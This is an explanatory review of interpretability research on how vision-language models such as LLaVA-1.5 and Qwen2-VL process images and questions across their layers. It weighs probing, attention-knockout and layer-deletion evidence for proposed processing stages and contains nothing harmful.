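# Processing stages across the layers of vision-language models

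## How a vision-language model is built and what a claim about stages says

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input, such as a photograph and a question about it, and produces text. Many papers call these systems multimodal large language models. Most follow one design, which *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides into three components. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A connector, a much smaller network, maps those vectors into the space of a language model's word vectors. The language model, or language backbone, then processes image and text together and generates the reply. The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same internal design, and developers usually train it on text alone before attaching a vision encoder.

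Several research groups report that this stack handles an image in a fixed order of stages, where a stage is a run of neighbouring layers that share one function. In the best-known account, the early layers take in the image, the middle layers combine it with the question, and the late layers prepare the answer. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, split the middle stage in two, making four. Testing for stages requires access to the vectors inside the model, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, much of it from a single family, LLaVA.

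### One photograph and one question

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* and tried it on a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a yellow car. When they asked it to give the colour of the man's shirt in a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow". LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with seven billion parameters, processes such a question as follows.

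The photograph goes first to CLIP, a vision encoder that learned to match images with their captions. At an input size of 336 by 336 pixels, CLIP divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026) and returns 576 vectors, one per patch. CLIP has 24 layers, and LLaVA uses the output of the second-to-last one.

Those layers already process the image extensively. In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small LLaVA-style model on the output of each CLIP layer in turn. The score on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, rose from 8.0 with layer 1 to 33.7 with layer 23, although middle layers worked better for some counting and locating tasks. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarise the general pattern in such encoders as a shift from local spatial structure to objects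 and their meaning. A claim about stages in the backbone doesn't cover this processing. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image passes through 55 transformer layers, and the first 23 come before the backbone, so an "early" backbone layer is early only for the text.

The connector comes next. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a two-layer network (the original LLaVA used a single matrix) that converts each of the 576 vectors separately into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size of the backbone's word vectors. The resulting image tokens occupy places in the input sequence as words do, though they need not match any word in the vocabulary. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a stored vector for each one. LLaVA-1.5 then arranges the input in a fixed order: a general system prompt, the image tokens, the question tokens, and a short marker that opens the assistant's turn. The end of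 that marker is the last position, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer.

The sequence now passes through the 32 layers of the backbone, a language model called Vicuna-7B. After each layer the model holds one vector for each position, the hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update, leaving aside bias terms and normalisation, as

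$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention module and $f_i^{\ell}$ that of the feed-forward module. Attention computes a weighted mixture of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on how well a query from position $i$ matches a key from each of the others. The feed-forward module transforms each position by itself. Attention is therefore the only channel through which anything about the photograph can reach the question or the answer.

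The plus signs mean that each layer adds to a running total rather than replacing it, so content that enters a hidden state at layer 3 can still be there at layer 30, whether or not any layer in between used it.

After layer 32 the model takes the hidden state at the last position, multiplies it by an output matrix $E$ with one row for each vocabulary entry, and converts the result into probabilities:

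$$P_N = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_N^{L})$$

Here $N$ is the last position and $L$ the last layer. The photograph can affect the first answer token only through that one vector of 4,096 numbers.

The way the backbone is trained could give it stages that have little to do with images. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper behind the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) first trained only the connector, on about 595,000 images with captions, while the encoder and backbone stayed frozen. They then trained the connector and backbone together on questions and instructions about images. Before this second phase, text alone had shaped every layer of the backbone.

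### What the causal mask settles in advance

Language models of this kind generate text from left to right, and during training no position may draw on the words that follow it. A causal mask enforces this. Before the softmax that yields the attention weights, the model adds a number $M_{s,t}$ to the score with which position $s$ attends to position $t$:

$$M_{s,t} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } t > s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

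A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so each position receives information from itself and from earlier positions only.

In LLaVA-1.5 the image precedes the question, so the hidden states of the 576 image tokens do not depend on the question at any layer. The image tokens enter the backbone straight from the connector, which has no access to the question. In each layer, attention at an image token mixes only states from positions up to the end of the image, and the feed-forward module uses only the token's own state. If the states at those positions do not depend on the question before a layer, they do not depend on it after that layer either, and this holds through layer 32.

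Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured how prompt order affects the states of image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model with 36 layers. They compared these states with the ones the model produces when shown the image alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and they attribute the remaining difference to the system prompt, which comes before the image. When the question came before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and similarity fell to 0.62 for the patches that changed most.

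Four of the five models tested did worse when the question was placed before the image. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects an image contains, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" every time, and its accuracy dropped from 0.871 to 0.500. Wang and colleagues point out that this order also prevents the question tokens from attending to the image. They instead changed the mask during training so that image tokens can attend to the question, and they report an average gain of 6.2% across 12 benchmarks. The argument above does not hold for a model trained this way.

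The image tokens keep changing as they pass through the backbone. They attend to one another, but a patch receives nothing from patches later in the sequence, a restriction that *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) removes in its own design. In a small qualitative test, *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) found that image-token states in deep layers had a semantic structure that fits both pictures and words, although these tokens had never attended to text. Work on the image can therefore continue through all 32 layers, but the image can be combined with the question only at the question tokens or the positions after them.

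The input layout therefore accounts for part of the reported order. Information can move from the image to the question to the last position, but not in the other direction. Before layer 1, the last position holds only the stored vector of a prompt marker, which is the same for every photograph. After layer 32, it must hold something the output matrix can turn into an answer. Image content that reaches the last position through the question tokens (the text-mediated route) needs at least two layers, because attention in each layer uses the previous layer's output. Even a model without clearly separate stages would therefore show image content reaching the last position after the start and an answer by the end.

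The layout doesn't determine the depth at which these steps happen or how sharply one gives way to the next. The attention mask allows question tokens to draw on the image at layer 1 as well as at layer 31. It also allows the last position to attend directly to the image tokens. A stage account can add findings on these points.

### Three claims inside one account

"The middle layers combine the image with the question" can mean three different things. It can be about what an observer can read from a layer, for instance that a classifier can recover the colour of a shirt from the hidden states after layer 16. It can be about movement, for instance that attention at layer 16 carries information from the patches that show the shirt to the position of the word "shirt". Or it can be about need, for instance that the model would get the answer wrong without what layer 16 does. Papers on stages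 easily move from one of these claims to another, often without evidence for the new claim.

Suppose a classifier finds "yellow" at the last position after layer 16 for the ironing photograph. This result could mislead, because the car is also yellow and the classifier may have detected the car's color. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists among the method's standard weaknesses that a probe can rely on something that merely correlates with the property in question, and that later layers may never use what the probe finds.

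Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a clear example of the gap between what a classifier can read from a layer and what the model uses there. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then copied the hidden state of one object from an image with two objects into the run for an image with one. At middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though linear classifiers recovered the count poorly from those states. At the final layers, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on the object positions, but copying the state had no effect. The experiment used toy images and a single small network without a language model, so it establishes that the gap can occur, but not how often it does in larger systems.

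In at least one study of vision-language models, the correct answer was often readable from intermediate layers when the output was wrong. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen models on altered images in which a familiar thing has an unfamiliar number of parts. Among the examples where the model wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe at some intermediate layer assigned more than half its probability to the correct count in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, so they had more freedom to construct an answer the model itself has no access to. But the study counted only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on examples it had not trained on, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. A map of where the correct count is readable would have placed the solution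 in the middle of these models, even though they answered incorrectly.

Whether information moves through part of a model is also a different question from whether the model needs that part. When researchers block attention from the last position to the question, the question's content may still arrive through tokens in between, a limit that Abhinandan and colleagues note for their own experiment. A small effect therefore shows only that the answer did not depend on this particular connection; it may still have depended on the question. A layer can also be indispensable for reasons unrelated to the image. If a model fails without layer 2, for example, that layer may have been combining word pieces into words.

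The last position starts with no information about the photograph, so if a probe can decode image content there at a given layer, that content must have moved there at or before that layer. This does not show what route the content took or whether the answer depended on the transfer.

### Grounding, depth and the length of the answer

The term "visual grounding" has two meanings in this literature. Yu and Lee use it for the earliest layers, where the hidden states begin to encode image content. Chen and colleagues use it for the task in the RefCOCO dataset, where the model has to locate the one object in a picture that a phrase refers to. LLaVA-1.5's training also included this task, with instructions to return the coordinates of a box around the region that a sentence describes.

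The two senses of "grounding" belong to different stages. A model can encode an image without a question, but it needs the phrase "the man in the yellow shirt" to locate him. Because of the attention mask, the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 cannot carry information about which object the phrase refers to. Locating is therefore a form of integration, and a paper that places grounding in the first layers need not contradict one that places it in the middle layers, since they may be using the word in different senses.

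Comparisons between models of different sizes usually use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 is at 0.50 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and at 0.44 in Qwen3-VL-8B. This assumes that stages lengthen in proportion to the number of layers, which has to be checked for each pair of models. Some papers also count layers from zero, so the same layer can have a different number in different papers. One layer is about 3% of a 32-layer model, and disagreements that small between papers don't matter much.

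Almost everything in a stage account concerns a single forward pass, one trip through the layers that yields one token. Longer answers take many. For an input sequence $S$ and an answer of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, *RI-Prune* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$P(Y \mid S) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid S, y_{<i})$$

Each answer token depends on the whole input, including the image, and on all the answer tokens before it. When Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to explain in detail what was unusual about the ironing scene, it produced roughly a hundred words. Each token took its own pass from layer 1 to layer 32, with a new last position that could attend to the same 576 image tokens. Even if late layers take little from the image during one pass, the model may still use the image for later tokens, because each pass starts again at layer 1.

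The experiments mostly avoid this complication through their choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues use questions that can be answered in one word or phrase, and Yu and Lee use yes-or-no questions. But the complication may be important, because *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that models can recognise writing in an image yet fail to use it in an answer, and that this gap closes when they first generate reasoning that puts the content into words.

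### The kinds of evidence

Some methods examine what information can be read from a given layer. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from one layer's hidden states. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate hidden state to show which words score highest. Other methods, such as the one in *LatentLens* (2026), compare the hidden states of image tokens with the model's representations of text. Partial information decomposition, which *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) applies layer by layer, estimates how much of the information about the answer comes from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only the two together.

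Attention knockout is the main tool for studying how information moves between positions. Researchers set chosen entries of the attention mask to minus infinity, which blocks attention from one set of positions to another at selected layers, then measure the effect on the answer. The method therefore detects only transfers that affect the answer.

The remaining methods change the hidden states or the layers themselves, so they give evidence about whether the model needs them. Causal patching replaces hidden states in one run with those from another and checks whether the answer changes to match, as Huang and Chang did with their counting network. Researchers can also remove or exchange the image tokens from a given layer onwards. Layer skipping, which *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) combines with attention knockout, omits several consecutive layers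 to show what the model can no longer do without them. Selective training updates some layers and freezes the others. Researchers can also change the architecture, for example by using models without a vision encoder, to test whether the stages keep the same order when the image enters the model differently.

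## The stages proposed for text-only language models

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that text-only language models process text in four stages. In this account, the earliest layers join pieces of words into whole words, the next layers build up features of meaning, later layers turn these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers narrow the choice. If the backbone of a vision-language model had these stages when it handled only text, it may keep them when it also processes images.

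### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues started from a simple experiment on ordinary pre-trained models. They deleted one layer, so that the hidden state passed unchanged from the layer before it to the layer after it, or they made two neighbouring layers run in the opposite order. They did this at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which are older open-weight models with 12 to 48 layers, and they did not retrain anything. On random text they then checked how often the most probable next token stayed the same, and how far the whole distribution had moved. For the second measure they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

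$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $P$ is the intact model's distribution over the vocabulary and $Q$ that of the disturbed model. It is zero when the two are identical.

The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on the most probable next token. Disturbing a middle layer had little effect, but disturbing the first layer ruined every model's predictions, whatever its size, and left probability spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

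Swapping two middle layers also did less harm than deleting one. The way layers add to the hidden state suggests why. Let $F_1(h)$ and $F_2(h)$ be what two neighbouring layers add to a hidden state $h$. The three cases are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normal:}\quad & h + F_1(h) + F_2\big(h + F_1(h)\big)\\
\text{swapped:}\quad & h + F_2(h) + F_1\big(h + F_2(h)\big)\\
\text{first one deleted:}\quad & h + F_2(h)
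\end{aligned}$$

If neither layer depends much on what the other has just added, the normal and swapped results are nearly equal, while deletion removes $F_1$ altogether. Lad and colleagues read their result as a sign that some operations can run in either order, and they ask for more experiments on this. That interpretation fits the idea of a stage as a run of layers with a shared function. It also means that a model's stages can have a fixed order even if its individual layers have no strict order.

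### The four stages and their signs

Lad and colleagues measured the stages in three more model families (Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), for a total of 16 models.

Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization. A tokenizer often cuts a word into pieces that mean little alone, such as "Liber" and "tarian", and the early layers are thought to merge them. A sign of this is local attention, in which a token attends mostly to the few tokens just before it. This bias is strongest in early layers and fades with depth. They also found individual early attention heads that move information from the first pieces of a word to its last piece. They treat the first layer separately, as an extension of the stored word vectors. Without it, the rest of the network has no usable information about the current token.

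In the second stage, feature engineering, the hidden states come to encode what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle at little more than 60% on this two-way choice, and then fell. The test therefore gives only modest support for a stage devoted to meaning.

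The other sign of feature engineering is a lack of progress towards the next token. Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to turn each layer's hidden state into a next-token distribution and computed its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

which is high when the probability is widely spread. (An even spread over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives about 15.6 bits.) Entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers, although the probes were already finding features there.

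The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins at about the midpoint, after which entropy falls steadily and the intermediate distribution moves towards the final one. It is marked by the appearance of prediction neurons, units in the feed-forward modules that each raise the scores of a few particular tokens. An active neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the hidden state, and the product $E\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$, where $E$ is the output matrix, shows which tokens' scores that vector raises. For a prediction neuron, most entries of this product are close to zero and a few are strongly positive. The stage is called "ensembling" because many such neurons, in several layers, are thought to determine the prediction together.

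In the last stage, residual sharpening, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. Suppression neurons have a few strongly negative entries instead, so they make particular tokens less likely. The feed-forward modules also add larger vectors than in earlier stages. To test this account, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating layers from the second half of a model made its predictions more concentrated, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. These results link the narrowing of predictions to the late layers, but not specifically to suppression neurons, because the repeated layers also contain other components.

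Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in more than one stage, and that the pattern is an average that individual tokens may not follow. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version of the work published at NeurIPS (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), still presents the four stages as a hypothesis in its abstract.

### How word pieces become words

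Later studies of detokenization show how much it can differ between tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state at the last piece of a split word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For most words, the model could repeat the whole word using the hidden state from after three to five layers. Some words needed up to 15 layers, and Llama2-7B could not repeat about 23% of words from any layer.

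Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the same stage without running a model at all. They split the first-layer attention scores of GPT-2 into terms that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. The term for a pair of tokens is

$$\frac{e_i\,W\,e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the stored vectors of the two tokens, $W$ combines the query and key weights of one attention head, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ come from normalisation. For the piece "tarian", one head gives its highest score in the whole vocabulary to "Liber". The position terms add a preference for nearby tokens. GPT-2 therefore has the means to begin merging pieces in its first layer, which sits awkwardly with the view that this layer works on the current token only. Weights alone cannot show how much the model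 relies on this.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account, using causal patching to trace English detokenization in Llama2-7B. This model is convenient here because LLaVA-1.5's backbone, Vicuna-7B, is a fine-tuned version of it. Busigin and Pinter split words that the tokenizer stores whole, then compared the hidden state at the last piece, two layers before the end, with the state the model produces for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

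The words "po-or" and "err-or" share their last piece, so any difference between their states at that piece must come from the first piece, and it can get there only through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last piece from the "po-or" run into the "err-or" run. Over 6,409 such pairs, copying it at the second layer ("Layer 1" in the paper, which counts from zero) closed 53% of the gap between the two words' states, the largest effect of any single component. The same operation closed 6.2% of the gap in ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

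Busigin and Pinter then used pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output now closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward output of the second layer closed 53%. So detokenization in this model takes two steps. Attention brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward module then combines it with the piece already there. Both steps appeared in all twelve models they tested. The method compares each split word with an intact version, so it cannot cover the words that need detokenization most, which are the rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits.

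Researchers disagree about how the feed-forward module contributes. Kaplan and colleagues describe retrieval from a "soft" inner lexicon, in which several vectors combine. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the module's output by factors between 0 and 4, saw the result change smoothly, and concluded that no discrete look-up takes place. Their test seems weaker than they suggest, because scaling down a vector that a look-up had produced would also weaken its effect smoothly.

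The two studies also give different depths for the same model. For artificially split words in Llama2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues could reliably match the hidden state to the original word only from layer 8, with a peak around layer 15. Busigin and Pinter found that for two-piece words, the state after the third layer already contained most of what the model needed. The studies used different inputs, but they differed more in what they tested. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the state resembled the word's stored vector, while Busigin and Pinter tested whether the later layers could build the word's representation from it. The same process can therefore seem to happen at layer 3 or layer 15 depending on the test, a difference of more than a third of the model's depth.

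The depth at which this stage ends also varies between models. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, complete most of the stage within one to five layers. Models that store a learned vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, take five to ten layers. Neither model size nor the number of layers explained this difference. Relative depth therefore doesn't reliably predict where the stage ends, even in text-only models.

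### Why a weak effect is hard to interpret

Because models tolerate the deletion of middle layers, much of the causal evidence in this field is harder to interpret. In a 32-layer model, the attention and feed-forward modules together make 64 additions to the starting vector at the last position. Deleting a layer removes two of them and changes the input to the layers above. If the answer stays the same, the layer may have contributed nothing relevant, another layer may have added much the same content, or a later layer may have compensated for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Lad and colleagues think overlapping pathways of this kind explain much of the robustness they found. A small effect from deleting layer 16 therefore doesn't prove that the layer played no part in the answer.

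Disturbing several parts together can expose such overlap, as Busigin and Pinter found with words split into five pieces. The three middle pieces help pass information from the first piece to the last. Corrupting one of them at a time did little damage. Corrupting all three at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the separate effects added together, because the intact pieces had partly compensated when only one was corrupted. This overlap is between positions instead of layers, but overlap between layers poses the same difficulty. The 72–95% figure applies to one disturbance at a time, so it doesn't show that the middle of a model is dispensable.

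### A middle phase of abstraction

A separate line of research arrives at a phase in the middle of the network by measuring the geometry of hidden states. A hidden state may have 4,096 numbers, but the states that real text produces lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is, roughly, the number of independent directions in which those states vary. A common estimator compares each state's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_{i1}$, with its distance to the second nearest, $r_{i2}$. In a space of many dimensions the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. If the density is locally even, the estimate from $n$ states is

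$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\,(r_{i2}/r_{i1})}$$

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied a generalised form of this estimator to five text models, each with 32 layers. They recorded the hidden state at the end of many 20-token passages. In four of the models the intrinsic dimension, which stayed in the tens throughout, began to rise at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the corpora, the dimension remained low at every layer, and untrained models showed no peak, so the peak seems to reflect learned language processing. At roughly the same depth as the peak, the hidden states become useful for tests of syntax and meaning and for other tasks, such as judging the tone of film reviews.

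This phase overlaps with the feature engineering stage of Lad and colleagues, although it is based on a quite different measurement. OPT is the exception among the five models, with the phase running from about layer 17 to 23. It is also the only one without rotary position encoding. Given Busigin and Pinter's findings on detokenization, a slower first stage might be delaying the later ones, but a single model is weak evidence, and the ten-layer delay is larger than their results would suggest. The rise and fall also occurs in smaller models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it for GPT-2, with similar peak values of about 19 to 22 in six models whose hidden states range from 768 to 2,048 numbers.

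Researchers disagree about what the peak means. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, had earlier found a similar profile in transformers trained on proteins and on images. In their interpretation, the states expand into many dimensions, contract into a compact form that carries the meaning, and are then decoded to reconstruct the output. They found that meaning is clearest in the low-dimensional stretch after the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues place the start of semantic processing at the peak itself. The two findings may be compatible, since meaning could become usable at an earlier depth than the one where it is clearest.

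### What the text account implies for images

Lad and colleagues studied only text, but their account implies that image tokens should need less detokenization than text tokens. A word piece such as "tarian" enters the backbone as a stored vector with no information about its neighbours, whereas an image token has already passed through 23 encoder layers in which patches exchange information. Experiments that skip the early backbone layers for image tokens but not for text test this prediction. It is uncertain because an object usually covers many patches, and the backbone might still have to join them. Early attention seems badly suited to joining them. In a 24 by 24 grid laid out row by row, the patch directly above a given patch is 24 positions back, too far for heads that favour the last few tokens.

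The same locality should delay the transfer of information from the image to the question. If early layers attend mainly to nearby tokens, a word in the middle of a question receives little from an image that ended several tokens earlier, so most of the transfer would happen after detokenization. But this prediction is based on how heads attend on average, and a few heads that attend to more distant tokens would be enough to make it wrong.

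In the late layers, prediction and suppression neurons at the last position act on a single hidden state and are defined by the tokens they make more or less likely. If the answer is "yellow", they should treat it the same way whether it came from a photograph or a written description. Under the semantic hub hypothesis, which holds that models represent different kinds of input in a shared form, the same would be true of the middle layers. Attention in the late layers could still retrieve details from the image, and if answers depended on this retrieval, image processing would continue into later layers than the text account suggests.

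The late stages may have no counterpart at the image tokens. In ordinary text training, the model learns to predict the next token at every position. The image models of Valeriani and colleagues also predicted an image piece by piece, and their final layers returned to an intrinsic dimension close to that of the input. LLaVA's training, by contrast, scores only the answer tokens, so the model is not trained to predict anything at the image tokens, and whatever the last layers do to them can matter only if a later position attends to the result.

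## Linear probes under changed prompts

Yu and Lee propose that in LLaVA-1.5, layers 1–4 encode the image, layers 5–11 combine it with the wording of the question, layers 12–15 reach a decision, and layers 16 onwards put that decision into the required form. They infer all four stages from one measurement, repeated at every layer. They trained a classifier to name a dog's breed from the hidden state at the last position, then changed the prompt and recorded how much accuracy the classifier lost.

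### One classifier per layer

The images are labelled photographs of dogs from ImageNet. Yu and Lee paired every training image with the same "anchor prompt", which asks "Does this image show an animal?" and tells the model to answer yes or no. They kept the prompt identical so that the classifier could not pick up hints about the breed from the text. They chose breeds over broad categories because a classifier that only separates animals from other things would stay accurate under almost any disturbance.

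For an image $x$ of breed $y$, let $e_x^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state at the last position after layer $\ell$. The classifier turns this vector into a probability for each of $N$ breeds, and $f_y^{(\ell)}$ is the probability it gives to the correct one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}} \log f_y^{(\ell)}\big(e_x^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of 16 training examples. The loss is zero if every correct breed gets a probability of 1, and $\log N$ if the classifier spreads its probability evenly. Yu and Lee trained 32 classifiers, one for each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and left the model itself unchanged.

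They kept only images for which the model confidently answered "yes" to the anchor prompt. For each changed prompt, they also required the model to give the expected answer. To have enough images left, they moved 300 per breed from ImageNet's training split to the evaluation set. This filter rules out the possibility that accuracy dropped because the model misunderstood the new prompt, but it also limits the results to questions the model answers correctly.

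Yu and Lee then applied the classifiers, without retraining, to new photographs of the same breeds under altered prompts. The first alteration changes only the wording, replacing "image" with "picture" or "show" with "feature". The meaning and the answer stay the same, so the change should affect a layer that has begun to combine the image with the words of the question, but not one that holds only image content.

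The negation prompt replaces "animal" with "plane", which makes "no" the correct answer. If a layer's hidden states reflect the model's decision, they should differ from those under the anchor prompt even though the photograph is the same. This test is imperfect because the new prompt changes both what the model must look for and the answer it must give.

Yu and Lee also changed the answer format, asking the same question but requiring the model to reply with 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. This changes the output token but not the decision. A layer's states should be similar under both prompts if the layer represents the decision in a general form, but should differ if it is preparing a particular token.

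### The results for LLaVA-1.5

In layers 1–4, accuracy remained fairly stable when the prompt changed. From layer 5 onwards, even a change of wording lowered it, and at layer 13 replacing "show" with "feature" lowered it by about 40%. The curves for wording and negation diverged at around layer 14. With changed wording, accuracy recovered in the deeper layers nearly to the level of the anchor prompt, but with negation ("plane") it stayed low. Changing the answer format had a similar effect to changing the wording up to about layer 12. Accuracy then rose until layer 15 and fell again.

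The boundaries between the stages are not fully settled. Yu and Lee end the integration of image and wording at layer 11 in one place and at layer 13 in others, including their conclusion. They also count four stages in their summary of the results but three in the conclusion, where they describe reasoning as a refinement within the later layers. These differences probably come from using two criteria that overlap. Integration lasts until layer 13 when judged by sensitivity to wording, while reasoning starts at layer 12 when judged by the answer format. The only wording effect that Yu and Lee quantify, the 40% at layer 13, falls within the range they assign to reasoning.

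The evidence for the last stage is more convincing because the results of all three changes support the same interpretation. When only the wording changes, the next token is still "yes" and accuracy recovers. Negation and the new answer format both change the next token, and accuracy is low in the late layers. We would expect this pattern if the next token increasingly shapes the hidden state at the last position. The stage also begins at a relative depth of 0.50, about where Lad and colleagues found that text-only models start turning features into candidates for the next token. Yu and Lee did not test Vicuna alone on written descriptions of dogs, so much of their map could describe how the backbone handles any question, with or without an image.

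### The same stages at other depths

Yu and Lee repeated the experiment on two other models. LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B divides the image into finer pieces than LLaVA-1.5, producing about four times as many image tokens, and was trained on a larger and more varied set of instructions. Its backbone, LLaMA-3, has broadly the same architecture as Vicuna but was trained on different text. Qwen2-VL-7B has a Qwen backbone, and its number of image tokens varies with the image's resolution.

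The table gives the layer ranges that Yu and Lee report, with relative depth in brackets.

| Behaviour of the classifier | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little affected by the prompt | 1–4 (0.03–0.13) | early layers, no exact range | 1 (0.04) |
| Sensitive to wording | 5–11 (0.16–0.34), elsewhere 5–13 (to 0.41) | middle layers, no exact range | 2–10 (0.07–0.36) |
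| Increasingly similar across answer formats | 12–15 (0.38–0.47) | 10–15 (0.31–0.47) | 10–20 (0.36–0.71) |
| Dependent on the answer token | 16–32 (0.50–1.00) | after 15 (from 0.50) | 21–28 (0.75–1.00) |

The stages in the first two rows together end at nearly the same relative depth in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, 0.34 and 0.36. Qwen2-VL becomes sensitive to wording three layers earlier, but this probably doesn't mean much, because Yu and Lee treat LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT as matching even though the start of their reasoning ranges differs by two layers. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL differ more in the later range where the answer format matters less and less, which covers 4 of 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5 and 11 of 28 in Qwen2-VL.

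Yu and Lee attribute this difference to the architecture of the backbone. LLaVA-NeXT differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its image tokens, its instruction data and the text its backbone learned from, yet the pattern stays almost the same, so they conclude that these factors cannot explain why Qwen2-VL differs. The argument is suggestive, but it assumes that a factor which made no difference between two LLaVA models would make none in Qwen2-VL either. LLaVA-NeXT has four times as many image tokens as LLaVA-1.5, whereas Qwen2-VL has a variable number, and Qwen's training text may differ from Vicuna's in ways that LLaMA-3's does not. Qwen2-VL also has its own tokenizer, its own way of encoding positions and four fewer layers. Attaching the same vision encoder to two backbones and training both on the same data would isolate the effect of the backbone.

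Yu and Lee acknowledge that they tested only models of seven to eight billion parameters because they lacked computing power. They also limit their conclusions to designs in which projected image tokens go straight into the language model. They expect that the stages could shift or blur in designs that combine image and text before the backbone, or that mix both kinds of token from the first layer. They say the same might happen if developers train the vision encoder along with the rest of the model, use finer or coarser image tokens, or train for other tasks. They don't list their use of a single dataset and a single anchor question as a limitation, although every boundary in the table depends on both.

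### Why accuracy can fall without any loss of information

Suppose that changing a word moves every hidden state at some layer by the same vector $d$. To choose between breeds $y$ and $z$, the classifier checks the sign of

$$(w_y - w_z)\cdot h + (b_y - b_z)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w_y$ and $w_z$ are the weights for the two breeds, and $b_y$ and $b_z$ are constants. After the change of wording, this expression grows by $(w_y - w_z)\cdot d$, a number that does not depend on the photograph. If the number is large, the classifier will favour some breeds whatever the picture shows, and its accuracy will fall. The hidden states nevertheless hold exactly as much information about the breed as before. A classifier trained on the new prompt could restore the accuracy just by adjusting its constants.

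The result at layer 13 therefore shows that the word "feature" shifted the last position's hidden state in directions that the classifier uses. The model may have integrated the words with the image, or information about the question may have reached the last position and shifted the state there without interacting with the image content. Such failures are likely when a classifier is trained on only one prompt, because it can't learn which differences between prompts to ignore. Retraining the classifiers on each changed prompt would partly distinguish the two cases by showing whether the breed can still be decoded from the hidden state.

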